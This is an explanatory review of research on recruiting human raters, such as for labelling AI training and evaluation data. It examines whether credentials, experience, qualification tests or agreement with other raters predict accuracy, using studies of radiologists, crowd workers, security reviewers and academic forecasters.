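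### Developers looking for security flaws

Researchers can also measure accuracy in software security, by giving reviewers code with known flaws. In one experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to check a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. No developer found all seven, and those with more experience were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also reported more false ones, so some may have scored well by reporting anything that looked suspicious. As in the workshops, the group was so small that even a correlation of 0.35 between experience and accuracy would not be statistically significant.

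An analysis of completed code reviews found that developers with more reviewing experience were more likely to miss a vulnerability. Senior reviewers may receive the hardest changes to check, which would make them look less accurate than they are. An experiment avoids this problem by giving everyone the same code.

Practice with security may be a better guide to who will find security flaws than years of programming. In *Less is More* (2022), developers reviewed code containing one of two vulnerabilities. One was the use of MD5, an outdated method of scrambling data that attackers can break. Developers' practice with security in five areas (incidents, responsibility, design, coding and reviewing) was related to whether they found it, and many who did said they already knew about the flaw. For the other vulnerability, only practice with security in coding was significantly related to finding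 it, and having taken security courses was not. A recruiter who needs raters to judge the security of AI-written code should ask what security work they have done and not rely on job titles or course certificates.

### General education among crowd workers

Degrees can also be a general sign of ability, even when their subject is unrelated to the task. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) recruited 165 American crowd workers and gave each of them 20 political texts to label, with written rules for one task, such as deciding whether a speech presented climate change as a security threat. The texts came from 14 political science papers. The researchers, who are PhD students in political science, labelled the same texts.

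Workers with at least a bachelor's degree agreed with the PhD students about 5 percentage points more often than other workers did (p = 0.030). But some tasks were easier than others, and with only 10 to 13 workers on each, graduates could have received more of the easy ones by chance. When Nakamura and colleagues compared workers on the same task and controlled for their other characteristics, the advantage shrank to about 3 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.382). The advantages of following the news closely and of answering a question about politics correctly each fell from 6 points to 2.

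They also jointly tested education, political knowledge, news consumption, politics coursework and time taken (F(5,14) = 0.30, p = 0.907). If none of these characteristics mattered, there would still be about a 91% chance of a result at least this strong.

Education may still matter, because the margin of error on the 3-point advantage runs from about 5 points worse to 11 points better. The test of political knowledge was weak, since it was a single question that 90% of workers got right. All the workers had also passed attention checks and had an approval rate of at least 95% on the platform, which had probably already excluded the weakest applicants.

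The study also measured agreement with the PhD students rather than accuracy. On one task, labelling emotive rhetoric, the three students agreed with each other no more than expected by chance. Nakamura and colleagues chose half of the texts given to crowd workers because AI models disagreed about them most, and some of those texts may have no right answer.

Rewriting the instructions made a clearer difference, at least on the one task where the researchers tried it. The PhD students' agreement with each other rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Crowd workers also agreed with one another more, but the rise in their agreement with the PhD students, from 60% to 66%, could be due to chance. A developer with a vague rubric should probably rewrite it before paying more for graduates. But the crowd workers were members of the public, so their results don't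 show whether a senior lawyer labels contracts better than a junior one.

### When experience teaches

Experience improves judgement when people find out promptly and clearly whether they were right. Burgman and colleagues give the example of weather forecasters, who make predictions under their own names and see the outcome within days. A forecaster who learned the result a year later would struggle to remember which signs had misled her, and one who never learned it could repeat the same mistake for her whole career. Ambiguous outcomes help little, because a forecaster can interpret them as confirming what she already believed.

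Mammogram screening gives much poorer feedback. American radiologists recall about 9% of healthy women for more tests, and roughly one recall in 20 leads to a cancer diagnosis. A radiologist who reads 1,000 mammograms a year will therefore find about five cancers and, at the average detection rate of 85%, miss about one. She may not learn of the miss until years later, if at all. Poor feedback could explain why readers with small caseloads do badly, but not why more practice stops helping at around 1,000 mammograms a year.

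Some radiologists get more feedback than others. In the Spanish study, radiologists whose teams followed up every woman they recalled were better at clearing healthy women (odds ratio 1.37). But only three of the 21 routine readers lacked such follow-up, so this comparison depends on very few people. Follow-up had no significant effect on overall accuracy.

Buist, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Radiologists’ Diagnostic Work-up Volume on Interpretive Performance*, counted how many follow-up examinations radiologists performed each year on women they had recalled themselves. Those who performed more caught more cancers but also raised more false alarms. Radiologists who performed 25 or fewer a year recalled 17.4 women for each cancer found, while those who performed more than 50 recalled 24.6. If feedback had taught them which alarms were false, you would expect those who performed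 more to recall fewer women per cancer found. But radiologists who recall more women also have more of their own recalls to examine, so their tendency to recall may explain the pattern better than anything they learned. The effect of feedback on mammogram readers is therefore plausible but poorly established.

In the frog ecology workshop, several of the most experienced people improved so much after a discussion with colleagues that the correlation between status and error went from 0.19 to −0.47. Burgman and colleagues argue that people learn faster from such discussion than from private feedback, which takes many repetitions. But the participants were answering the same questions a second time, after seeing each other's numbers and clarifying what the questions meant. They may have improved those answers without getting better at answering new ones.

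The same reasoning suggests that recruiters should value experience in which people found out about their mistakes. A programmer usually learns within minutes that her code doesn't run, but someone who checks code for security flaws may never hear about the ones she missed. Ten years of programming should therefore teach a person more about whether code works than about whether it is safe. Experience as a rater may teach very little, since a person can label thousands of items without finding out which labels were wrong. When two candidates have equally long careers, it makes sense to ask how each found out about their mistakes.

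## Do qualification-test scores predict accuracy on the work that follows?

Test scores can predict later accuracy well when the test closely resembles the work. In a project on skin lesions, taking the answer for each image from the rater with the best practice score raised accuracy from 57% to 78%. There is much less evidence that reading tests or simple aptitude tests help. Most projects report only how many people passed, so readers can't tell how closely individual scores tracked later accuracy.

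### An exam for eye doctors

Even experienced specialists can fail a test in their own field. *Development and Application of a Standardized Testset* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Chinese government institute built a set of 6,327 retinal photographs for checking diagnostic software. Raters sorted the photographs into seven classes: no diabetic eye disease, four stages of it, other eye diseases, and images too poor to grade. Every candidate for rater had to be a board-certified ophthalmologist with at least five years of clinical experience. All received the classification rules in advance, but only 15 of the 47 who took the image exam reached the pass mark of 80%. The paper gives the exam's length as 100 images in one place and 120 in another.

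The 15 who passed then labelled between 1,000 and 1,500 photographs each. Their accuracy averaged 83% and ranged from 75% to 90%, with 13 of them above 80%. The hospitals' own staff, who ranged from graduate students to associate professors and had taken no central exam, had already labelled the photographs, and 61.64% of their labels were correct.

The exam probably explains only part of that 21-point gap. The graders who passed had extra training and shared instructions, while each hospital had set its own requirements. Those graders also helped create the answer key. Each photograph went to a team of three, and when all three agreed, the project accepted their label and planned to have senior graders review only one in ten of these photographs. If it kept to that plan, more than half of the labels in the answer key had no independent check.

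The average of 83% may also be too high. Wang and colleagues report that the final label matched all three raters for 55.41% of photographs, the majority for 16.02%, a minority for 26.81% and nobody for 1.76%. If a minority means one rater out of three, average accuracy was

0.5541 + 0.1602 × 2/3 + 0.2681 × 1/3 ≈ 0.75

This is lower than all of the passers' exam scores, which ranged from 80% to 87%. You would expect some drop whenever a recruiter selects people on a test that depends partly on luck. On a 100-image exam, an ophthalmologist whose true accuracy is 75% has about a 15% chance of scoring 80% or more.

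The exam was also too short to rank the people who passed. With 100 images, luck gives scores a standard deviation of about 4 points, so 15 equally good raters could easily have scored between 80% and 87%. Over more than 1,000 photographs, that standard deviation falls to about 1 point. The later range of 75% to 90% therefore reflects real differences between raters, or between the batches of photographs that their teams received. Wang and colleagues say the raters' performance fits their exam results, but they don't publish each rater's exam score and later accuracy.

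Finding out whether the exam picked the more accurate ophthalmologists would have required giving the same work to some of the 32 who failed. *Improving Data Quality via Pre-Task Participant Screening in Crowdsourced GUI Experiments* (2026) uses this design for a much simpler job. Participants first resize an image on their screen to match a physical size and then do a pointing task. The researchers keep the data from people who failed the first step, so they can simulate samples with larger or smaller shares of such people. Labelling projects could make a similar comparison by hiring a few candidates who narrowly failed, though they would have to pay for some bad labels.

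### Practice scores on skin lesions

Better evidence that scores predict accuracy comes from *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* (Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood, 2024), which analysed the answers of 315 people who used a phone app to sort pictures of skin lesions into seven types. Centaur Labs, which employs Duhaime, runs the app and sells medical labelling. About two thirds of the participants were medical or pre-medical students, and one in ten had no medical experience.

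Three quarters of the pictures were practice images, for which people saw the right answer after responding. The rest were test images without feedback, and people didn't know beforehand which kind they would see. Biopsies had confirmed the cancers in the test set, so the answer key depended less on expert opinion than the one for retinal photographs, though it still relied on expert consensus for some harmless lesions.

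Groups that scored higher on the practice images also scored higher on the test images. The 154 people who answered the fewest practice images got 38% of them right, and 35% of the test images. The 26 people who answered between 1,000 and 3,000 practice images got 71% of them right, and 65% of the test images.

Each test image received 21 to 25 labels, so the researchers could compare different ways of using the scores. The table also gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy rates for each of the seven types. Because 60% of the test images showed ordinary moles, someone who called everything a mole would have an accuracy of 60% but a balanced accuracy of only 14%.

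| Label taken from | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One rater chosen at random | 56.9% | 53.9% |
| The rater with the best practice score | 78.0% | 69.0% |
| A simple vote of all raters | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| A vote weighted by practice score | 79.6% | 79.9% |

Choosing a single rater by practice score raised accuracy by 21 points and balanced accuracy by 15. The best scorer's accuracy was slightly higher than the 74.7% that dermatologists had averaged on the same kind of task. But when the researchers combined two dozen labels, weighting them by practice score added only 1.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 2.3). A developer who buys one label per item therefore has much more to gain from testing raters than one who buys 20.

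The exact weights hardly mattered. The simplest method gives each vote a weight equal to the rater's practice accuracy, *a*. Another method derives the weight from probability theory. Since a wrong answer could be any of six other types, a vote should favour the chosen type over each of the others by

log(6a / (1 − a))

Someone who guesses at random is right one time in seven and gets a weight of zero. A rater with 70% accuracy counts 1.9 times as much as one with 40%, compared with 1.75 times under the simple method. The two methods gave different answers for only 0.5% of the images. Hasan and colleagues also tried adjusting for the particular lesions each person tended to confuse, but this gave an accuracy of 79.0%, slightly lower than with the simpler weights. They suspect that many people had rated too few images to estimate their individual habits well.

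Using only the top scorers also has a drawback. A vote of the best seven reached 80.3%, but the best one or two did worse than the whole crowd on rare lesions, as the balanced accuracy of 69.0% shows. A rater can have a high overall practice score and still be weak on rare cases, just as the worker who marked nearly every medical scan as healthy looked accurate overall.

These scores were also far better measurements than a normal qualification test gives. The 60 most active people gave 77% of all answers, and each of them labelled more than 500 images. Some of their practice came after they had labelled test images, so the scores did not always come before the work. A 20-question test before the job starts would predict accuracy less well.

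### Reading tests and other aptitude tests

Recruiters can reuse a general aptitude test for many jobs, but such tests seem to improve accuracy only a little. In *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*, Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015) gave crowd workers three tasks: estimating how many people were in a photograph, rating the sentiment of tweets, and finding the word that didn't belong in a list. They compared five ways of admitting workers:

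- no screening
- a reputation requirement (more than 100 completed tasks and 95% approval)
- a reading test, with at least four of five questions right about a college-level paragraph
- training on the task, with at least eight of ten practice items right
- both the reading test and the training.

Each version ran with and without a bonus for matching the majority, which made ten groups of 40 workers per task.

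Mitra and colleagues conclude that screening and training beat both no screening and a reputation requirement. A bonus hardly helped, except for workers admitted on reputation. This suggests that a short test is more useful than a platform's approval rating.

The differences were small, however. Mitra and colleagues report a chi-squared statistic of 149.12 for agreement with the answer key across 59,375 answers. That gives a Cramér's V of √(149.12 / 59,375), or about 0.05, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). If between 55% and 90% of answers were right, a typical group's accuracy was only about 2 to 4 percentage points above or below the average for its task. They don't report whether workers with five correct answers on the reading test did better than those with four.

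*Knowing Your Annotator*, the study of people who label emotion, used even simpler tests. Participants turned a mouse wheel to follow the brightness of a green screen for one minute and the pitch of a tone for another. They then used the wheel to rate how engaged a player seemed in 30 one-minute videos of shooting games. *Knowing Your Annotator* reports 80% accuracy, meaning that the tests correctly classified 16 of 20 people as reliable or unreliable on the videos.

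The tests classified 16 of the 20 raters correctly, but ten of those were crowd workers, who were all unreliable on both the tests and the videos. The other ten raters were researchers or master's students with relevant training, and the tests classified only six of them correctly. Three failed the tests but did well on the videos, and one passed the tests but narrowly missed the standard on the videos. Accepting every trained rater and rejecting every crowd worker, without using the tests, would apparently have been right for 19 of the 20.

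None of the ten crowd workers was found reliable, even though they had the best scores on these tests out of 25 recruits. But the study may have been unfair to them. They used their own equipment at home, while the trained group worked in one room with the researchers present. The videos also had no answer key, so the researchers compared each person with the median of the others in their group, and a careful crowd worker would look unreliable if the others were careless.

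### Knowledge tests and work samples

Knowledge tests can exclude people who couldn't understand the material. *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026) describes a project in which raters judged videos that explain scientific papers. Before watching the videos about a paper, they had to answer seven of ten questions about its background correctly. This makes raters less likely to blame a video for gaps in their own knowledge. But someone who knows the background may still be a poor judge of whether a video would teach others.

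Work samples test the judgement that the work requires, but people who pass them don't always stay accurate. The *QuALITY* project later removed 11 of the 45 people who passed its reading test because their accuracy fell below 75% in one round of work. It removed most of them after the first or second round. Overall, the 45 agreed with the answer key 91.2% of the time, though their own votes had helped to decide the key.

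The project screened its question writers more thoroughly than its raters. It received 169 applications, mostly through advertisements and invitations aimed at writers, teachers and literature graduates. It paid 37 applicants $30 each for a trial of about two hours, in which they wrote ten questions about a new passage. Three researchers marked the results and hired 22 people, of whom only two later lost the work because of poor quality. Writers and raters were held to different standards, so their dropout rates aren't directly comparable, but a two-hour trial gives a recruiter far more to judge than a few multiple-choice answers.

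A test shows what someone can do when they are trying, assuming they took it themselves. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) therefore added a test of endurance in *A Needle in a Haystack*. They first asked 200 crowd workers to judge three summaries on six criteria, such as grammar and faithfulness to the original text. Only 26 people made at most one mistake and passed an attention check. These 26 could then do ten longer tasks, which took about an hour altogether, and 12 finished them. One of the 12 had passed the first test but then submitted answers faster than most people could have read the articles, and agreed much less with the others.

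Making a test stricter doesn't necessarily help much. The *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) project tried several versions of its screening before the main work. After the first version, raters recognised 54.9% of emotions correctly, and the researchers suspected that the test wasn't filtering out weak raters. After a later version, accuracy rose to 59.2% and agreement between raters rose from 37.9% to 41.3%. The researchers concluded that complicated screening may lose many participants while improving the data only slightly.

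None of these projects gave all three kinds of test to the same people, so they can't show which kind predicts best. The strongest results are for tests that use the same items as the work, as with the skin lesions. In hiring research, job-knowledge tests predict performance slightly better than work samples, but for a narrow task such as grading photographs, a sample of the task already tests most of the knowledge needed.

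### What pass rates show

Many projects report a low pass rate as a sign of quality. *SimpleToM* (2024), which tests whether AI models understand what characters in short stories know, asked workers to judge five stories and admitted only those who answered acceptably on all five. *EgoNormia* (2025), which tests models' understanding of social norms, screened 350 people recruited online and admitted 33%. The table compares other projects that required both a credential and a test.

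| Project | Credential required | Test | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Board certification, 5 years' practice | 100 or 120 photographs | 15 of 47 (32%) |
| *QuALITY* | 1,000 accepted tasks, 98% acceptance rate | 10 reading questions | 45 of 148 (30%) |
| *SimpleToM* | "Masters" badge, 10,000 approved tasks, 98% approval | 5 stories | 19 of 100 (19%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,000 approved tasks, 99% approval | 3 summaries | 26 of 200 (13%) |

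These rates suggest that people with the same credential differ a great deal, or at least that the credential doesn't guarantee a pass. They don't show that the tests predict accuracy, because admitting 13% of candidates at random would give the same pass rate as the test that Zhang and colleagues used.

A low pass rate may also be due to poor pay or unclear instructions. Zhang and colleagues paid $1 for their first test, which they estimated at about $2 an hour, and 31% of the workers failed the attention check. Some of those who failed might have been accurate on better-paid work.

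Pass rates determine the cost of finding each rater. Zhang and colleagues spent $514 to find 12 people, or about $43 each. *QuALITY* paid $5 to everyone who took the test and another $5 to those who passed, or about $21 per successful worker before platform fees. These costs are small if each person then does many hours of work.

### Screening by agreement with other raters

When there is no answer key, recruiters often keep the raters who agree most with everyone else. This works if people make mistakes independently. Suppose that each item has two possible labels, that a rater is right with probability *a*, and that the majority of the other raters is right with probability *q*. If their mistakes are unrelated, the share of items on which she agrees with the majority is

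a·q + (1 − a)·(1 − q)

because they agree either when both are right or when both are wrong. The majority of five raters who are each right 80% of the time will be right 94% of the time. A rater with 90% accuracy will agree with that majority on 85% of items, and a rater with 60% accuracy on 59%. Agreement then separates good raters from bad ones almost as well as an answer key would.

Screening raters by their agreement with the majority can backfire when most raters share an error. Suppose 20 of 100 items contain a trap that fools most people, so the majority is wrong on those 20 and right on the other 80. One rater gets 90% of the ordinary items right but only 10% of the traps. Another gets 90% of both right. The first is right on 74% of all items and agrees with the majority on 90%, while the second is right on 90% and agrees on only 74%. A recruiter who requires 80% agreement would hire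 only the less accurate rater.

Zhang and colleagues found that workers can agree with one another and still show little sign of accuracy. They gave the workers who had finished both tests a new task, comparing summaries with a reference text. Agreement was 0.53 among the eight who completed it and 0.08 among unscreened workers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the eight workers' scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with experts' judgements. The confidence interval runs from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be anything from strongly negative to fairly high.

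GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' judgements, so random variation in those judgements probably doesn't explain the weak result. Workers from another recruitment service agreed with the first group but not with the experts. Both groups of workers may have understood the task in the same way, and differently from the experts. On an earlier task, the screened workers agreed with each other more than three researchers did with each other, so a recruiter who looked only at agreement would have preferred the workers.

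Mitra and colleagues also found that agreement can improve more than accuracy. They had chosen the photographs of people so that they knew roughly how many people each one showed. Screening, training and bonuses affected agreement with the majority (Cramér's V of 0.13) almost three times as much as agreement with the known answer (0.05), partly because half of the groups earned a bonus for matching the majority. In a second experiment, workers judged how credible tweets were. Changing the bonus scheme affected how often they agreed with one another, but made no significant difference to how often they agreed with three librarians.

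Specialists who have passed a test can share errors too. In the retinal project, two of the three ophthalmologists outvoted the third on 2,356 photographs. The senior graders apparently kept the majority's label for only about 1,014 of these, or 43%. They also seem to have overturned nearly 190 unanimous labels, though the initial plan was to review only 369. They may have reviewed more after finding errors. If they didn't, they rejected about half of the unanimous labels they checked, and many similar errors probably remained among those they didn't check.

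Developers can look for errors that raters share by mixing in items whose answers they can establish another way, such as lesions with a biopsy result. If there are none, they can send a sample of the unanimous labels to people with different training. Using expert consensus as the answer key helps only if the experts are right. *RiskCueBench* (2026), a test of whether AI models can spot early signs of danger in videos, had crowd workers label 50 videos and kept those who agreed with the experts on more than 98% of the category labels. If each video had one such label, a worker who disagreed with the experts once would fail, even if the worker was right.

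## Which predicts better when both are measured on the same people?

When researchers measured both, accuracy on a few earlier questions usually predicted later accuracy better than rank, citations or specialism did. Academics as a group still came closer to the truth than members of the public. Most of this evidence comes from people forecasting the results of experiments, and none of it comes from people rating AI answers.

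### Forecasting how hard people will work

DellaVigna and Pope (2016) make the most detailed comparison in *Predicting Experimental Results*. They paid 9,861 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes and gave them a point for each pair of presses. They randomly assigned the workers to 18 groups of about 550, each with a different incentive. Some groups earned a bonus for every 100 points, others earned money for the Red Cross, and one saw only a message asking them to try as hard as they could.

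DellaVigna and Pope then told forecasters the average scores of three groups: 1,521 points with no bonus, 2,029 with a bonus of 1 cent per 100 points, and 2,175 with 10 cents. Forecasters predicted the averages of the other 15 groups. The actual averages served as the answer key, so scoring did not depend on expert opinion. The researchers did not look at these averages until the academics had finished.

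The 208 academics were mainly economists and psychologists whom the researchers found through conferences on behavioral research. The table shows how many points people's forecasts were from the truth, and the rank correlation between their forecasts and the true order of the 15 incentives.

| Group | People | Average error of one person | Average error of five people's mean forecast | Average rank correlation |
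|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 208 | 169 | 114 | 0.42 |
| PhD students in economics | 147 | 171 | 118 | 0.48 |
| Undergraduates | 158 | 188 | 115 | 0.45 |
| MBA students | 160 | 198 | 129 | 0.37 |
| Online workers | 762 | 272 | 173 | 0.42 |

The academics were about 100 points closer than the online workers, who did worse than someone guessing at random between 1,500 and 2,200 (an average error of 225). In a pool with equal numbers of academics and online workers, being an academic would correlate at about 0.42 with accuracy, which is about as high as the figure for job-knowledge tests in hiring. But PhD students did as well as the academics, so requiring a finished doctorate would not have improved accuracy.

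Academics were no better than the other groups at ranking the incentives. The two results are compatible because people without the credential tended to forecast too low for every group. A quarter of the online workers guessed an overall average at least 200 points below the true one. Someone who forecasts every group 200 points too low has an average error of 200 but a perfect rank correlation.

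Rating tasks differ in the same way. A rater who scores each answer from 0 to 10 has to get both the level and the order right, while a rater who picks the better of two answers only needs the order. Credentials might therefore matter more for scoring than for comparing, though DellaVigna and Pope did not test this on raters.

### Rank, citations and specialism

Among the academics, neither higher rank nor more citations went with greater accuracy. Full professors' errors were on average 16 points larger than assistant professors', and associate professors' were 24 points larger. Academics with ten times as many citations had errors about 10 points larger on average. These differences may be due to chance, since none was statistically significant when DellaVigna and Pope considered rank, citations and field together.

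Knowledge of the subject made no clear difference either. Academics who had written a paper on the topic of a given incentive were no better at forecasting its effect, and the margin of error rules out an advantage of more than about 8 points. Academics who had used online workers in their own research were no more accurate than those who hadn't.

DellaVigna and Pope found no sign that senior academics, who may be busier, hurried or read the instructions less carefully. Full professors made up 55% of the 314 academics invited but only 45% of those who completed the forecasts. The study would understate the value of seniority if the professors who didn't take part were unusually good forecasters, but there is no obvious reason to expect that.

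The academics expected the 15 most-cited among them to be more accurate than the rest, and PhD students to be less accurate. They were wrong about both, so their expectations would have been a poor guide to choosing forecasters.

### One question as a test

One of the 15 forecasts, for a bonus of 4 cents per 100 points, worked as a very short test. Forecasters already knew the results for 1 cent and 10 cents, so anyone who assumed that people work harder for more money could narrow the answer to between 2,029 and 2,175. The true average was 2,132. Academics missed it by 88 points on average and online workers by 265, an error large enough to put an answer well outside that range.

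People who did better on this question also did better on the other 14. Being 100 points closer on the trial question went with being 31 points closer on the others for online workers, 24 points for students and 10 points for academics. A standard conversion makes it possible to compare the trial question with citations:

r ≈ t / √(t² + n − 2)

where t is the estimated effect divided by its standard error and n is the number of people. The trial question's correlation with accuracy is about 0.52 for online workers, 0.34 for students and 0.18 for academics. For citations among academics, it is −0.16. These are rough figures, because DellaVigna and Pope adjusted their estimates for other characteristics. With 208 academics, each of the last two also has a margin of error of about 0.14. One question was therefore a weak predictor of academics' accuracy, but still a better one than citations.

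The trial question may have worked so well for online workers because it caught people who hadn't understood the task. That is useful in recruitment, but it isn't the whole explanation. DellaVigna and Pope repeated the analysis with seven other questions or sets of questions in place of the trial. All seven predicted accuracy on the remaining questions for students and online workers, and five did so for academics. The ability to forecast these results seems fairly general.

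The trial question was much less useful for predicting who would put the incentives in the right order. Among students and online workers, a trial answer 100 points closer to the correct one predicted a rank correlation only 0.02 to 0.03 higher, and among academics the effect could be due to chance. Like the credential, the trial question mainly identified people who got the overall level right. A recruiter who needs raters to compare answers should therefore test them on comparisons rather than scoring.

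Credentials may also have failed here because academic knowledge added little. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* compares the academics with a model that draws straight lines between the three known results and ignores the psychological effects that behavioral economists study. For the 4-cent bonus, a straight line between the results for 1 cent and 10 cents gives 2,078 points, which is 54 points from the actual result and closer than the average academic. Experts are more likely to have an advantage on questions that such a simple rule cannot answer.

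The model is less accurate for the two groups that earned money for the Red Cross. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) describes a "selfish" version, which assumes that workers don't care about the charity, and an "altruistic" one, which assumes that they care as much as if the money were their own. The selfish version would miss the two results by about 390 points on average and the altruistic version by about 190. The average academic missed by 173, so academics did slightly better than the altruistic version on a question about people's motives.

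### Choosing the best fifth

DellaVigna and Pope then simulated a recruiter's choice. They used a formula to predict each person's accuracy on the other 14 questions from their accuracy on the trial question, the time they spent and how confident they were. They built the formula from nine tenths of each group and applied it to the remaining tenth, repeating this until everyone had a prediction, so that they never tested the formula on people whose data they had used to build it. The table shows the average error on the 14 questions.

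| Group | Everyone | Top fifth | Top fifth, chosen without the trial question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 175 | 173 | 175 |
| Students | 189 | 150 | 163 |
| Online workers | 272 | 184 | 223 |

The best 93 of the PhD, undergraduate and MBA students combined had errors about 14% smaller than the academics' errors. Without the trial question, their lead was only 12 points and could be due to chance. The best online workers came close to the academics, although online workers as a whole were almost 100 points behind.

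Selection didn't help among the academics, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. If scores follow a bell curve, the top fifth on any predictor averages 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 58 points in academics' errors, the expected gain is about 0.18 × 1.4 × 58, or 15 points. The observed gain was about 2 points, with a margin of error of 18. For students, the same calculation gives 40 points, and the observed gain was 39.

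As with the skin lesions, a developer who can afford several opinions may not need to select raters so carefully. The average of five untested academics' forecasts was 114 points off, closer than the forecast of one carefully chosen student. The average of five undergraduates' forecasts was equally accurate, and that of five online workers was about as accurate as one academic's forecast.

But averaging removes only the errors that people don't share. DellaVigna and Pope treat each forecast as

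forecast = truth + shared error + personal bias + noise

where the shared error affects everyone in the group on a particular question, and the personal bias affects all of one person's forecasts. They estimate that the shared errors had a standard deviation of 107 points among academics, compared with 67 among everyone else. The academics' largest shared mistake concerned a bonus of 1 cent per 1,000 points. They predicted an average score of 1,657, but workers scored 1,883. DellaVigna and Pope suggest that such errors may come from a common misreading of the research literature. Hiring more people with the same training won't correct them.

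The other groups had a different weakness. Their forecasts were 110 points too low on average, compared with 41 for academics. This is easier to fix, because a developer can measure a constant bias on items with known answers and correct for it.

### Do the results hold for other forecasts?

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, found a similar pattern on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where more than 4,700 people made 53,298 forecasts about the results of 100 research projects. Results were available for 66 of the projects. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in a project's field did not help. People who were accurate about one study tended to be accurate about others.

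This is better evidence for testing than the keyboard experiment, because the earlier and later forecasts are about different studies, not just different questions in one survey. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend giving more weight to forecasts that are likely to be accurate. A panel of motivated repeat forecasters was more accurate than other people, but repeat forecasters in general were not, so practice alone doesn't explain who does well.

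Confidence is a less dependable guide than past accuracy. In the keyboard experiment, students and online workers who expected to get more answers right had smaller errors, but on the platform, more confident forecasters were less accurate. Recruiters should therefore be wary of asking applicants how good they are.

The gap between experts and the public can also be much larger than on the platform. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026) asked 127 economics professors and a representative sample of German adults to predict what share of people in a survey would support higher spending on schools. The true share was 77%. The professors predicted 65% on average and the public 47%. Better-educated members of the public were more accurate than others but still much less accurate than the professors. Among the professors, specialising in the economics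 of education was largely unrelated to accuracy, much as reputation was only weakly related to it among life scientists.

Before making their predictions, some members of the public learned that 78% of people had supported higher spending in a similar survey in 2019. Their average prediction was still 53%. Many apparently made little use of the 78% figure, which was almost the right answer, and the online workers who missed the obvious range for the 4-cent bonus may have made a similar mistake. A good screening question might check whether applicants use the information in the instructions. Grewenig and colleagues did not test such a question, but the 4-cent forecast suggests it could work.

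### Weighting experts by test scores or citations

Risk analysts often need figures that nobody has measured, such as how far radioactive dust would spread after an accident, so they ask several experts and combine the answers. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, which are questions from their field whose true answers the analysts know or will learn later. The model rewards statistical accuracy and informativeness (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019).

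Experts answer each seed question with a range. For example, an expert might give a low and a high value and say there is a 90% chance that the truth lies between them. Over 20 questions, about two true values should fall outside her ranges. If ten do, her calibration score will be close to zero. This score is the probability of seeing a mismatch at least as large as hers if her stated probabilities were correct. She also gets an information score, which is higher when her ranges are narrower. Her weight is

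weight = calibration × information

unless her calibration falls below a cut-off, in which case her weight is zero.

Suppose one expert scores 0.5 for calibration and 1.0 for information, a second scores 0.2 and 1.5, and a third scores 0.001 and 3.0. Multiplying the two scores gives the first two experts weights of 0.5 and 0.3, so they contribute 62.5% and 37.5% of the combined answer. The third expert gave very precise answers that were usually wrong, and contributes nothing because their calibration score is below the cut-off of 0.01.

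Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang (2008), in *On the performance of social network and likelihood-based expert weighting schemes*, compared these weights with weights based on citations. They used seven panels of four to eight experts from a European and American study of nuclear accidents. An expert's citation weight depended on how many papers by the other panel members cited her. They ignored self-citations, which often outnumbered citations by the rest of the panel. The table shows each method's calibration multiplied by its information, so higher is better.

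| Panel | Seed-question weights | Citation weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early health effects | 0.169 | 0.0005 | 0.015 |
| Internal radiation dose | 0.644 | 0.043 | 0.058 |
| Transfer to soil and plants | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |
| Transfer to farm animals | 0.840 | 0.285 | 0.199 |
| Wet deposition | 0.103 | 0.089 | 0.002 |
| Dry deposition | 0.118 | 0.061 | 0.0003 |
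| Atmospheric dispersion | 0.382 | 0.124 | 0.064 |

The seed-question weights came first in all seven panels, but the comparison favours them because Cooke and colleagues used the same seed questions to set the weights and to score the results, and chose the cut-off that gave the best score. A fair comparison would set the weights using some seed questions and score them on others.

The comparison between citation weights and equal weights doesn't have this problem. Citation weights did better than equal weights in four panels and worse in two, leaving aside soil and plants, where every method failed. Citations may therefore carry some information about accuracy, even though analysts had chosen the experts partly for their publications and the panels probably contained few people with weak records. But on early health effects, citation weights did far worse than equal weights.

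Cooke and colleagues also tested citations as a way to select experts, which is closer to hiring. In four panels, they removed the experts whom no other member had cited and weighted the rest equally. Calibration fell in two panels, stayed the same in one and rose in one. In the panel on early health effects, removing one uncited expert cut calibration from 0.092 to 0.035. Requiring citations could therefore exclude someone whose answers improve the panel's calibration.

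A test in which raters give probabilities also needs a scoring rule that rewards honesty. Cooke and colleagues warn against weighting experts by the probability they gave to the true answer. Under that rule, a rater can raise her expected score by overstating her confidence. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that answer A is correct and a 40% chance that B is. If she reports this honestly, her expected score is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. If she claims to be certain of A, it is 0.60.

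### Evidence from hiring

In the hiring research that Sackett and colleagues reviewed, job-knowledge tests predict performance better than years of experience do (correlations of 0.40 and 0.07). If applicants' true accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and these correlations applied to rating, hiring the top fifth by a job-knowledge test would raise average accuracy by 5.6 points, and hiring the most experienced fifth would raise it by about 1 point. The correlations are averages from separate studies of each predictor, so they don't compare tests and experience on the same people.

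The dispute over range restriction matters for the size of these correlations but probably not for their order. Years of experience would have to vary only about one sixth as much among the people hired as among all applicants to shrink a correlation from 0.40 to 0.07. An employer would have to hire almost entirely on experience, and from a narrow range of it. Restriction could more easily change the order of job-knowledge tests and work samples, because their estimates are close together.

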